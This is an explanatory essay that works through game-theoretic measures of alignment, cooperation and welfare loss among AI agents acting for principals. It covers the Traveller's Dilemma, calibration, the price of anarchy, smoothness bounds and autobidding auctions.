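When every player has identical preferences, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by leaving it. But there may be worse equilibria. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both take the Autobahn, 1 each if both take the beachfront, and 0 if they take different routes. Collective alignment is 1, but both taking the beachfront is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone gets 0.

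When preferences are very similar but not identical, the only equilibrium can be a terrible one. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the Traveller's Dilemma, a game in which two travellers claim compensation from an airline for identical lost luggage. The following rules are a reconstruction that fits the numbers in their proof. Each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 1 to 99. If the claims are equal, the airline pays them in full. If they differ, it pays both travellers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $1 for the other.

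If both claim 99, they get 99 each. But then either could claim 98 and get 100, leaving the other with 97. The other would then do better by claiming 97, and so on down to 1, where neither can gain because a higher claim would get 0 instead of 1. The only equilibrium therefore gives them 1 each. Ideal welfare is 100 and the average if each got his worst payoff is 0, so falling from 99 each to 1 each loses 98% of the range. CA is 0.97, because their payoffs never differ by more than 3 (own calculations).

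Under the maximum norm with k possible claims, collective alignment (CA) is 1 − 3/(k + 1) and the share lost is 1 − 2/(k + 1) (own calculations). Both approach 1 as k grows, even when each agent has its principal's preferences and makes no mistakes.

The bound still holds here, since ideal welfare exceeds maximal welfare by only 1 and the bound allows 1.5. High CA means that there is an outcome nearly everyone would be happy with, but self-interested players may not reach it. Each traveller's choice depends on the 2 or 3 dollars he can gain at the other's expense, which are tiny compared with the payoffs they share. IA has a similar weakness.

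### Strong preferences can drown out weak ones

IA doesn't change when we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, but CA does. Suppose two agents have exactly opposite preferences and one has payoffs M times as large as the other's. Then CA = 1 − 4M/(M + 1)² (own derivation):

| Ratio of magnitudes M | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective alignment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

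The agents' preferences are equally opposed in all four cases, but as M grows, the group's preferences become almost the same as the stronger agent's. Two agents who agree about nearly everything could therefore have a CA of 0.96, but so could two who agree about nothing, if one of them gets almost no weight.

The formula behaves this way because the gap between ideal and maximal welfare stays fixed as the stakes grow. If the payoffs are M and −1 in one outcome and −M and 1 in the other, ideal welfare is (M + 1)/2 and maximal welfare is (M − 1)/2, so the gap is always 1 (own calculation) and becomes a smaller share of what is at stake as M grows. CA is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of the group's total payoff is out of reach, but a poor guide to whether anyone has been sacrificed to get the rest.

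Sourbut and colleagues chose this dependence on scale. They require CA to stay the same only under changes that preserve the preferences of every individual and of the group, and they prove that it does when the players' payoffs are affinely independent, which rules out exactly opposite preferences. The table shows why they need that condition. The group ranks the outcomes exactly as the stronger agent does at both M = 3 and M = 100, so individual and group preferences are the same in the two cases, but CA rises from 0.25 to 0.96.

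The magnitudes for the passengers are 1 and 3. Sourbut and colleagues suggest this difference might mean that Passenger 1's preferences matter less, or that his payoff is "cheap" in a setting where passengers can pay each other.

### Calibration

The scale of the agents' payoffs doesn't affect what they do when each acts alone, but it matters when they cooperate, because raising their joint welfare usually means trading one agent's payoff against another's.

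For example, suppose agent 1 alone chooses between X and Y, and agent 2 can only try to influence the choice:

| Outcome | Agents' payoffs | Principals' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Y | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |

Each agent ranks the outcomes exactly as its principal does, so IA is 1 for both. Acting alone, agent 1 chooses X, and the principals' average welfare is 5. If the agents cooperate to maximise their joint welfare, they choose Y, because it gives the agents an average of 3 instead of 0.5. The principals' average welfare then falls from 5 to 3 (own calculations), even though both agents are faithful and cooperate perfectly.

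Agents are calibrated when r, the principal's payoff magnitude divided by the agent's, is the same for every principal-agent pair. The agents in this example are not calibrated, because r is 10 for the first pair and 1 for the second. As a result, principal 1's interests count a tenth as much among the agents as they would if both pairs had the same r.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control and perfect cooperation still guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. Each agent shares its principal's preferences, so such an improvement would also benefit at least one agent and harm none. The agents' welfare would then rise, which is impossible if it was already at its maximum. X and Y are both Pareto-optimal, so this guarantee doesn't determine which one the agents will choose.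 If the agents are also calibrated, their welfare is the principals' welfare multiplied by a constant, plus another constant, so the same outcome is best for both groups.

Calibration is unnecessary if the agents' collective alignment is exactly 1, because agents who all want the same thing have nothing to trade. But if each agent also shares its principal's preferences, then the principals must all want the same thing too. Agent designers can't make principals agree, so calibration probably matters in any realistic case.

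In the route game, passenger 1 has magnitude 1 and car 1 has magnitude 3, so r is 1/3 for the first pair and 3/3 = 1 for the second. The paper's appendix lists the correct magnitudes but swaps the two values of r. According to the appendix, fully aligned cars might not choose what is best for the passengers, because the ratios differ. In this game they would choose what is best, because both passengers like BA best and any positive weights lead to BA (own calculation).

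Calibration matters a lot for the actual cars, which are not fully aligned. When they cooperate, they have no reason to prefer BA to AB, although BA is better for the passengers. If we divide car 1's payoffs by 3, every r becomes 1. The cars' welfare is then 2 at AB and 3.33 at BA, so they would choose BA (own calculation). This rescaling changes how much car 1 counts without changing any car's preferences. If we instead multiplied car 1's payoffs by 10, the cars would choose AB.

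Sourbut and colleagues also simulated 100,000 games and found that uneven ratios can reduce the principals' welfare even when every agent is perfectly aligned and the agents' own welfare is at its maximum. Their bound on the principals' loss includes miscalibration as a separate remainder term.

### Can we add up the payoffs of machines?

One objection is that "agent welfare" may not mean anything. A car's behaviour shows that it prefers the Autobahn, and we could learn from its choices between gambles how much it prefers AB to AA compared with AA to BB. But we can't learn from its behaviour alone whether its payoffs run from 0 to 6 or from 0 to 600. If the scale is arbitrary, then the cars' welfare, their CA and the ratios r are arbitrary too.

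Sourbut and colleagues accept that artificial agents may have no welfare in the everyday sense, but reply that we can still describe cooperation as mutual gains that leave nobody worse off. Agents that exhaust such gains reach a Pareto-optimal point. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, every such point maximises some weighted sum of the players' payoffs. We can therefore describe the agents as if they were maximising a weighted sum, and infer the weights from the point they choose. The weights might come from the principals' instructions, from exchange rates between goods, or from what each agent can produce with the resources available. They needn't be fair, and we don't have to set every r to 1.

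I think this reply partly works. It doesn't require feelings or a natural unit of machine payoff, and it correctly treats the weights as a feature of how agents make deals. But it has three limits.

The weighted-sum result holds only if the agents can randomise together. Without a shared signal, no pair of strategies gives both cars more than the 3.2 they each get by taking the Autobahn with probability 0.8. But no weights would lead them to choose this point, since either AB or BA always has a higher weighted total (own calculations). If the cars can see the same coin toss, they can use it to choose between AB and BA and get 4 each, so the result holds again.

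Observed deals may also leave the weights uncertain. If the cars settle on AB, we learn only that car 1's weight is at least as large as car 2's. If they fail to cooperate and end up at AA, we learn nothing about the weights.

The third limit is that agents seeking mutual gains and agents maximising total welfare can choose different outcomes. Agent 1 loses by moving from X to Y, so agents that only make mutually beneficial deals would stay at X. To describe them as maximising a weighted sum of payoffs, we would have to give agent 1's payoff at least six times the weight of agent 2's (own calculation). So the example shows cooperation harming the principals only if we count agent 1's sacrifice as cooperation, as we do when we maximise the sum of the payoffs as written.

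Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, takes a stricter position on scale. The paper restates the classic welfare theorem that competitive markets lead to Pareto-efficient results under certain conditions, adapting it to an economy in which AI systems also make decisions. Perrier classifies each AI system as a tool, a delegate acting for a principal, an agent whose own welfare counts, or a being whose welfare counts for other reasons, such as sentience. Perrier ignores delegates' objectives when judging whether a change makes anyone better off. In a delegation game, this would mean judging outcomes only by the principals' payoffs, as Sourbut and colleagues ultimately do.

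Perrier measures a delegate's failure by subtracting the principal's welfare from the delegate's objective. The principal's loss is then at most twice the largest absolute difference. Perrier points out that the subtraction makes sense only if both are on a common scale. A delegate whose objective is ten times its principal's welfare will always choose what the principal wants, but the difference between the two is nine times that welfare (own calculation). IA avoids this problem by standardising both sets of values first.

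But standardising removes the information we need for calibration. If each agent's payoffs were on its principal's scale, r would describe the pair instead of depending on an arbitrary choice of units. We would still need to compare payoffs between principals, but we already assume we can do that whenever we average them. The paper on delegation games therefore assumes less than Perrier about agents, but just as much about principals.

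### Disagreement about what counts as fair

Even with a common scale, the average isn't the only reasonable measure of a group's welfare. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several good equilibria that favour different players. In one game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The first player gets 4 and the second gets 1 if both choose Bach, each gets 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and neither gets anything if they choose differently.

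Maximising the sum of the payoffs leads to Bach, with a total of 5 instead of 4. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off player leads to Stravinsky. Maximising the product of the payoffs, which John Nash proposed for bargaining, leads to choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both players can see. This gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Each rule is sensible, but if one player's agent maximises the sum and the other's maximises the payoff of the worse-off player, the agents go to different concerts and both players get nothing.

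Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They tested it by training agents separately and then pairing them. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In two bargaining games, agents trained on the same welfare function did slightly worse with separately trained partners than with the partners they had trained with, and agents trained on different functions did much worse. One learning method used no explicit welfare function, but its separate training runs of the concert game still settled on different outcomes, so agents from different runs failed when paired. Principals can therefore end up with agents that have incompatible ideas of fairness, even if the principals never chose those ideas.

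The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions and switches when it notices that its partner is following a different one. Pairs of such agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable function in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility by insisting on a single function until the flexible agent follows it, so the side less willing to compromise decides how much weight each principal receives. In the experiments, each agent also knew the other's payoffs, which makes it much easier to tell a different idea of fairness from cheating.

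In the route game, the passengers have no such disagreement, because BA gives each of them his highest payoff and so is best by the sum, the minimum and the product (own calculation). The cars do have to divide something. Stastny and colleagues note that the outcome chosen by Nash's product doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's payoffs, while the outcomes chosen by the sum and the minimum do. However, Nash's method needs a disagreement point, meaning what each player gets if they fail to agree, and it can leave a player worse off when more becomes available to the group.

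If we take AA as the cars' disagreement point, each car's gain from a deal is its payoff minus 3. At AB, car 1 gains 3 and car 2 loses 1, so car 2 would refuse. Car 1 would refuse BA for the same reason. The product of the gains is highest if they toss a fair coin between AB and BA, which gives each car an expected gain of 1. Multiplying car 1's payoffs by ten no longer changes the result. The passengers' welfare under this deal averages 4, up from 2.5 at AA but still 1 short of the maximum (own calculations). It falls short because the deal is fair by the cars' payoffs, not their passengers'.

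## Collective capability and the price of anarchy

In the adjustable prisoner's dilemma that Sourbut and colleagues use, faithful and competent agents lose almost everything when x is small. The figures in the proof fit a game in which two players get 1 − x/2 each if both cooperate and x/2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

Defecting is better for a player by exactly x/2, whatever the other player does. If x is 0.01, each player defects to gain an extra 0.005, and both end up with 0.005 instead of 0.995 (own calculation). So the loss is greatest when the players have least to gain by defecting. Better control can't reduce this loss. The agents would have to do better than their equilibrium, and we can only measure how much better they do if we know how bad the equilibrium is.

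### The price of anarchy

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the usual measure, the price of anarchy, in 1999. It is maximal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, w0:

PoA = w\* / w0

A price of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome, and a price of 3 means that the worst equilibrium gives the players a third as much as the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the price is 3. It is 199 in the version with x = 0.01, and 99 in the Traveller's Dilemma with claims up to $99, even though collective alignment in that game is 0.97 (own calculations). Some authors invert the fraction. *Distributed control and game design* (2019), for instance, puts the worst equilibrium in the numerator, so the price lies between 0 and 1 and a price of 2 becomes 1/2.

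The price of stability is maximal welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. It equals the price of anarchy if a game has only one equilibrium. They differ for the two drivers with identical preferences, who get 3 each on the Autobahn, 1 each on the beachfront and 0 if they separate. The price of stability is 1, because the best outcome is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 3 if the drivers can use only pure strategies. Mixed strategies add an equilibrium in which each driver takes the Autobahn with probability 1/4. Both roads are then worth 0.75 to each driver, so neither gains by changing, and the price of anarchy is 3/0.75 = 4 (own calculation).

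Whether to use the price of anarchy or the price of stability depends on whether anyone can choose the equilibrium. A traffic service could tell both drivers to take the Autobahn, and neither would have a reason to ignore it. The price of stability measures the loss that would remain even with this kind of coordination. Sourbut and colleagues use the worst equilibrium instead, because it also captures the losses of agents who want the same thing but settle on the wrong way of getting it.

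### How collective capability is defined

The price of anarchy describes a game, whoever is playing it. Collective capability (CC) describes how well a particular set of agents cooperates in that game. Agents have a CC between 0 and 1 if their welfare is always at least

w_ε + CC · (w\* − w0)

where w_ε is the welfare of the worst ε-equilibrium, meaning the worst combination of strategies in which each agent misses at most its own fraction ε of the attainable payoff. For agents that make no mistakes, w_ε equals w0, so CC is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and maximal welfare that they close. For the cars, w0 is 3 and w\* is 4. Cars that end up at AA have a CC of 0, and cars that toss a shared coin to choose between AB and BA have a CC of 1.

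The link to the price of anarchy takes one step. Competent agents with a CC of 0 are sure of only w0, which is w\* divided by the price of anarchy. They can therefore lose up to

w\* − w\*/PoA = w\*(1 − 1/PoA)

For the cars, this is 4 × (1 − 3/4) = 1. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2, the regret at mutual defection. If CC is above 0, the largest possible loss is multiplied by 1 − CC.

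Sourbut and colleagues considered treating the ability to cooperate as part of the game itself, but rejected this approach because it mixes up the agents' ability to cooperate with how far their preferences agree. Under this approach, cars that could see the same coin toss would count as playing a bigger game, in which each strategy specifies an action for heads and one for tails. The only sensible thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma would be to defect, and agents that were better at cooperating would not have been in one.

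In the route game, such an ability has to include some way for the cars to bind themselves, such as a contract, a norm or an authority that assigns routes. A shared coin doesn't help if each car still acts in its own interest, because each then takes the Autobahn whatever the coin shows. To get 4 each, a car that loses the toss has to take the beachfront against its own interest (own calculation). The definition of CC is deliberately neutral about the mechanism. It scores whatever welfare the agents reach, even if they reach it by accident. This defect becomes important when we try to split the loss.

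The paper's appendix gives an example in which the cars can err. Car 1 has an individual capability (IC) of 0.9, car 2 has an IC of 0.7, and their CC is 0.5. Each car's ε is the highest probability with which it takes the beachfront, here 0.1 for car 1 and 0.3 for car 2. If the cars make this error with probabilities e₁ and e₂, their welfare is 3 + e₁ + e₂ − 5e₁e₂ (own derivation). Within these limits, welfare is lowest when neither errs, so the worst ε-equilibrium is still AA, with welfare 3. A CC of 0.5 then guarantees the cars a welfare of at least 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 3.5.

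This guarantee barely constrains the passengers' welfare. If the cars can randomise together, the passengers' welfare could be anywhere from 2.75 to 5 (own calculation). It would be 2.75 if the cars split their time equally between AA and AB, and 5 if they always chose BA. The appendix puts the passengers' regret between 0.875 and 4.5, or between 0.44 and 2.25 when averaged instead of added. The upper end is right, but the lower end should be 0, because the cars may do better than the guaranteed welfare and the appendix considers only strategies that give them exactly that amount.

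### Why the measure uses a difference

If we add 10 to all the cars' payoffs, their preferences stay the same, so they still drive to AA. But maximal welfare becomes 14 and welfare in the worst equilibrium becomes 13, so the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 14/13. If we subtract 3 instead, welfare in the worst equilibrium is 0 and the price is undefined. If we subtract 3.5, the price is −1 (own calculations). The difference w\* − w0 is 1 in all of these cases.

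The price of anarchy is a ratio, which makes sense when payoffs have a natural zero. Travel times and sums of money have one, and much of the research concerns traffic, scheduling and auctions. But an agent's behaviour does not determine a natural zero for its payoffs.

The difference has the opposite weakness, since doubling every payoff doubles it. CC divides one difference by another, so for agents without errors neither change affects it. But rescaling only one agent's payoffs can change CC. If we divide car 1's payoffs by 3, as we did to calibrate the cars, AB and AA both have a welfare of 2 and BA has 3.33. Cars that choose AB then have a CC of 0 instead of 1 (own calculation).

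Differences also carry over from agents to principals more cleanly than ratios do. If each passenger's payoffs are his car's payoffs plus 10, control is perfect and the agents are calibrated. The cars and the passengers both lose 1 at AA, but the price of anarchy is 4/3 for the cars and 14/13 for the passengers.

### Three ratios in the route game

The inefficiency literature normally assumes that the players in a game are the ones whose welfare we care about. Sourbut and colleagues extend its ideas to games that are only a proxy for the game that matters. In the route game, we can form three different ratios (the last two are own calculations):

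| Who chooses, and whose welfare counts | Maximal welfare | Welfare at the worst equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars choose, and the cars' welfare counts | 4 | 3 (AA) | 4/3 |
| The passengers drive themselves, and their own welfare counts | 5 | 3 (AB) | 5/3 |
| The cars choose, and the passengers' welfare counts | 5 | 2.5 (AA) | 2 |

The passengers lose half of the welfare available to them, but an engineer who tested the cars against each other would find the ratio of 4/3 and conclude that selfish driving wastes at most a quarter.

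The cars' ratio doesn't limit the passengers' ratio. If AA were worth 0 to both passengers, the cars would still end up at AA and their ratio would still be 4/3, but the passengers would get 0 out of a possible 5. If both passengers liked AA best, their ratio would be 1. So a low price of anarchy among agents is good for principals only if control holds, and even then we have to adjust it for the scale and zero point of the principals' payoffs.

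The ratio of 5/3 depends on an unlikely equilibrium, AB. Passengers who drove themselves would end up there only if passenger 1 took the Autobahn. That route is never better for him than the beachfront, and it is worse if there is any chance that the other car is on the Autobahn. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominated. If we assume that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, BA is the only equilibrium left and the ratio falls to 1 (own calculation). Researchers who study advertising auctions make the same assumption, and their results also depend on it.

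### What small errors can do

Increasing ε can't raise w_ε, because every strategy combination that was an ε-equilibrium before is still one. But w_ε may not fall either. In the route game, it stays at 3 until 1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ falls below 5, so two equally careless cars could each take the wrong road 40% of the time without doing worse together than perfect cars (own calculation).

In other games, small errors can do much more damage. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, there is a game in which the only equilibrium is ideal for everyone but the worst ε-equilibrium destroys nearly all welfare. Their proof measures an error as a share of the best payoff, while the formula for IC measures it against the range from best to worst payoff. The version below (own construction) adds a worthless option, C, so that the errors equal ε by both measures. Each agent picks A, B or C, and the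 first payoff belongs to the agent that picks the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A and get 100. Now suppose both choose B. Each agent gets 0.95, and given the other's choice, the worst it could get is 0 and the best is 1. Each agent's IC is therefore 0.95, but together they lose more than 99% of the welfare they would have if both chose A. We can make the remaining welfare as small as we like by replacing the 1s with a smaller number x and the 0.95s with 0.95x.

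This happens because IC takes the others' behaviour as given. Each agent's mistake lowers its own payoff by almost nothing but lowers the other agent's by 99, and neither loss appears in the other agent's score. In a test against a partner that had already chosen B, each agent would look nearly perfect. An agent that still chose B when its partner chose A would have an IC of 0, so testing with competent partners would reveal the problem.

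Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues proposed a condition in 2010 that rules such games out. A game is (ε, Δ)-robust if every ε-equilibrium is within a distance Δ of a true equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues use it to limit the welfare lost through errors:

w0 − w_ε ≤ (2Δ/n) · Σ (the range of each player's payoffs)

In the only equilibrium, both cars take the Autobahn. If each car has an ε of 0.1, neither takes the beachfront more than 10% of the time, so Δ is 0.1. Each car's payoffs span a range of 6, so errors can lower welfare by at most (0.2/2) × 12 = 1.2, though here they don't lower it at all (own calculation). In the fragile game, the pair of B choices is as far from the equilibrium as possible, so Δ is 1 and the limit is useless.

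With more than two agents, Δ must measure the distance between whole combinations of strategies, because the agents' separate errors add up. Suppose three agents get 1 each if none of them errs and 0 otherwise. If each errs 1% of the time, they lose about 3%. With Δ = 0.01, the formula would give a maximum loss of only 2% (own calculation).

### Guarantees that survive errors

To check the robustness condition, we have to find all the ε-equilibria, which is hard in a large game. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument bounds the price of anarchy using an inequality about payoffs, without finding any equilibrium.

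Take any two outcomes, s and s′. Starting from s, let each player in turn switch alone to its part in s′, and add up the payoffs that the players get from their own switches. Write W for the players' total payoff. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for some λ above 0 and μ above −1, if for every s and s′

Σ uⁱ(s′ⁱ, s⁻ⁱ) ≥ λ · W(s′) − μ · W(s)

where s⁻ⁱ means that the others stay where they were. So if s′ is much better than s, some players must gain a good part of the improvement by moving alone. For players without errors, the argument runs as follows:

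1. Let s be an equilibrium and s′ the best outcome. No player gains by switching alone, so each one's payoff at s is at least what it would get from its own switch.
2. Adding these up gives W(s) ≥ λ · W(s′) − μ · W(s).
3. Collecting the W(s) terms gives W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(s′), so the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ.

If the players make errors, we need all payoffs to be non-negative. An agent that misses a fraction ε of the range between its worst and best payoff gets (1 − ε) · best + ε · worst. That is at least (1 − ε) · best, since the worst payoff isn't negative. So each agent gets at least 1 − ε times what it would get from its own switch, where ε is now the largest error of any agent. The inequality becomes W(s) ≥ (1 − ε)(λ · W(s′) − μ · W(s)), and therefore

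w(σ) ≥ (1 − ε)λ / (1 + (1 − ε)μ) · w\*

Dividing both totals by the number of players turns them into averages, and the argument also works for mixed strategies σ if we take expected values.

Published results support this derivation. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) gives the version for games in which players minimise costs, where the limit is λ/(1 − μ) because the signs are reversed. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), approximate equilibria weaken the guarantee by an additive term proportional to ε. Likewise, the formula above falls by about ελ/(1 + μ)² for small ε. It also can't overstate the guarantee in the fragile game. With ε at 5%, that game has an ε-equilibrium with exactly 0.95% of maximal welfare, so no valid λ and μ can guarantee more.

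The best values for the cars are λ = 3/4 and μ = 3/8. The smoothness condition is tightest when s is BA and s′ is AB. Car 1 gets 3 if it alone switches to the Autobahn, and car 2 gets 0 if it alone switches to the beachfront. These payoffs add up to 3, which is exactly the minimum the condition requires (3/4 × 8 − 3/8 × 8 = 3). The guarantee is 6/11 of maximal welfare, or 2.18, although the equilibrium gives 3. If each car has an ε of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 2.02 (own calculations).

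So the guarantee can be well below the truth. The best limit that the argument can give is called the robust price of anarchy, and the real price may be lower. In the cost version, the two are equal for the worst game in the class of congestion games, but not for every game in the class. In these games, each player's cost depends on how many others use the same roads or machines. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* shows that the limit isn't tight when the players' costs always add up to more than the cost to the group, and that the argument doesn't apply at all if they add up to less at even one outcome.

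In return, we get a guarantee that covers more than Nash equilibria. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) describes Roughgarden's extension theorem, by which the same limit holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on one another, but no player would do better by committing in advance to a single strategy. Some simple learning procedures get close to such an equilibrium after relatively few rounds. This matters for software agents that learn by repeated interaction, since they may never settle on a Nash equilibrium.

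The cost version also keeps the players' own costs separate from the cost to the group, which suggests a way to apply the argument directly to principals. In the route game, the passengers' total payoff is at least 5/3 of car 2's payoff at every outcome. Car 2 can always get at least 3 by taking the Autobahn, so if it is competent, the passengers get at least 5 in total, or 2.5 on average, whatever car 1 does. This is half their maximum and matches the ratio of 2 (own calculation). The argument needs a link between what an agent gets and what the principals get, which is itself a kind of control, but it doesn't need car 1 to have any control or competence.

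### Automated bidding in advertising auctions

Researchers have proved efficiency guarantees of this kind for automated bidding in online advertising, a large commercial use of delegated software. Websites often auction their advertising space to advertisers. Instead of choosing their own bids, many advertisers now give a goal to an automated agent, which bids for them in a large number of auctions. Each advertiser is a principal with one agent, and these agents compete.

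Auction theory traditionally assumes that a bidder maximises the value of what it wins minus what it pays. Bidding agents usually have a different objective, which *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) sets out formally. Agent i maximises the total value of the advertising slots it wins, subject to a return-on-spend constraint:

total value won ≥ τᵢ × total payment

The advertiser sets the target τᵢ, which is at least 1. With a target of 2, the agent has to win at least $2 of value for every $1 it spends, but beyond that it doesn't try to save money. Advertisers can also set a budget. An autobidding equilibrium is a state in which every agent does as well as it can within its constraints.

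In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If bidders maximise value minus payment, the ad slots go to those who value them most. With bidding agents, they may not. According to *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the price of anarchy is at most 2. Their measure is liquid welfare, which counts an advertiser's value only up to what its target and budget would allow it to pay.

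This example shows how welfare gets lost (own construction). Advertiser 1 values slot X at 10 and slot Y at 1. Advertiser 2 values slot Y at 10 and has no use for X. Both have a target of 1. Agent 1 wins X for nothing, so it can spend up to 10 elsewhere without breaking its target. It bids 12 for Y, agent 2 bids 10, and agent 1 wins Y and pays 10. Agent 1 still meets its target because its total value is 11. Agent 2 can't outbid it, because paying 12 for a slot worth 10 would break its own target. The total value in this equilibrium is 11, compared with 20 if each slot had gone to the advertiser who valued it most. The ratio between the two totals approaches 2 as advertiser 1's value for Y approaches 0.

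The same auction also has a good equilibrium. If agent 2 bids 20 for Y, agent 1 can't afford to outbid it, and agent 2 pays only what agent 1 bids. The price of stability here is 1, so the damage depends on which equilibrium the agents settle on.

Theorists have calculated how much the ratio depends on the auction format and the constraints. The comparison draws mainly on *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022), *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (2023), *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) and *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026). Several of these papers put the worst equilibrium in the numerator, so the table shows the reciprocals of their figures.

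| Auction | Bidders | Price of anarchy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Maximise value minus payment | 1 | *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* |
| Second-price | Maximise value with a return target | 2 | *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* |
| First-price (winners pay their own bid) | Maximise value with a return target | 2 | *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* |
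| Generalized second-price | Maximise value, without uniform bidding | Can be unlimited | *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* |
| Any deterministic auction | Maximise value with a return target and a budget | At least n, the number of bidders | *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* |

The results for second-price auctions assume that no agent uses a dominated strategy, such as bidding less than a slot is worth to it. Without this assumption, the price of anarchy in these auctions can also be unlimited. The generalized second-price auction extends the format to several slots on one page and has been the usual choice in online advertising for almost two decades. An agent bids uniformly if it bids the same multiple of its value in every auction, as the agents in the example above do. Agent 1, for instance, bids 12 times its value.

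*Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) defines equilibria using the multiple of its value that each agent bids. The multiple is between 0 and 1 for agents with only a budget, which bid below their values to make the money last. It is 1 or more for agents with a return target, because winning some auctions cheaply lets them pay more than their value in others.

A simple example (our own) explains the last row of the table. Suppose n advertisers compete for one slot, and each values it at n but has a budget of 1. Giving the slot to any one of them produces a liquid welfare of 1, because the winner can't pay more than its budget. A lottery with equal chances gives each advertiser an expected value of 1, so the total liquid welfare is n. An auction that always picks a definite winner can't match this, however well the agents bid.

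A bound on the price of anarchy also applies only to agents that have reached an equilibrium. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* notes that autobidding agents may not reach an equilibrium through repeated adjustments, even when one exists. The proof that an equilibrium exists in second-price auctions also needs a careful rule for ties.

The ratio of 2 is measured on the objective that the agents pursue, so it has the same limitation as the cars' 4/3. An advertiser who wants profit would not want to pay 10 for a slot worth 1. In the example, the advertisers' combined profit is 1, and the website collects 10. If both had bid for profit, advertiser 1 would have won X for nothing and advertiser 2 would have won Y for 1, for a combined profit of 19. Measured by profit, the ratio is therefore 19, and it grows without limit as advertiser 1's value for Y approaches 0 (own calculations).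 Advertiser 1 could protect itself here by asking its agent for a return of 2, which raises the question of when principals gain by misinforming their own agents.

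## The bound on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues combine their measures in a single inequality. It puts an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret, given how well aligned, competent and cooperative the agents are. If σ stands for the strategies that the agents play, then

ŵ\* − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂(1 − IA) + r\* · [(w0 − wε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w0)] + R(σ)

The sum runs over the n principal-agent pairs, and m̂ is the magnitude of a principal's payoffs. K is the constant from the bound on collective alignment. The right-hand side has three parts:

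- The control term, (4K/n) · Σ m̂(1 − IA), covers misalignment between each agent and its principal. A pair adds more to it if the principal's payoffs are larger.
- The cooperation term is r\* times the bracket. The bracket is the most welfare that the agents can have lost by their own payoffs. Within it, w0 − wε comes from individual mistakes and (1 − CC)(w\* − w0) from gains that the agents could have made by cooperating but didn't. The factor r\* converts agent payoff into principal payoff, and it can be any number between the smallest and the largest of the ratios r.
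- The remainder, R, corrects for using one conversion rate when the pairs have different ones.

The names are slightly misleading. An agent's competence is half of what "control" means, but its effect appears in the cooperation term.

### How the proof works

The proof turns a statement about the principals' payoffs into one about the agents' payoffs, adding a term wherever the two might differ. We can follow it in the route game at AA, where the passengers' regret is 2.5. The numbers use the midpoint shift and the maximum norm, for which K is 1. Under the maximum norm, an IA of 0 doesn't necessarily mean opposite preferences, but Sourbut and colleagues point out that the upper bounds still hold.

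1. Call the principals' best outcome ŝ\*, which is BA here. Write each principal's payoff as its magnitude times its standardised payoff, plus its shift. The shifts cancel when we subtract one outcome from another, so the regret is exactly the average over principals of m̂ · [û_ν(ŝ\*) − û_ν(σ)]. At AA this is ½ × [1 × 2 + 3 × 1] = 2.5.
2. Replace the principals' standardised payoffs with the agents'. At any one outcome, the two differ by at most K times the distance between the lists, and that distance is 2(1 − IA). We have to make the replacement at two outcomes, ŝ\* and the actual one, so each pair adds at most 4K(1 − IA) times m̂. Averaging over the pairs gives the control term.
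3. What remains is the average of m̂ · [u_ν(ŝ\*) − u_ν(σ)]. This equals the average of r · [u(ŝ\*) − u(σ)], because r is m̂ divided by the agent's own magnitude m. At AA it is ½ × [⅓ × (2 − 3) + 1 × (6 − 3)] = 1.33.
4. Use the same rate r\* for every pair. The average then becomes r\* · [w(ŝ\*) − w(σ)], and the difference that this makes is the remainder, R.
5. Replace w(ŝ\*), the agents' welfare at the principals' best outcome, with their maximal welfare w\*, which is at least as large.
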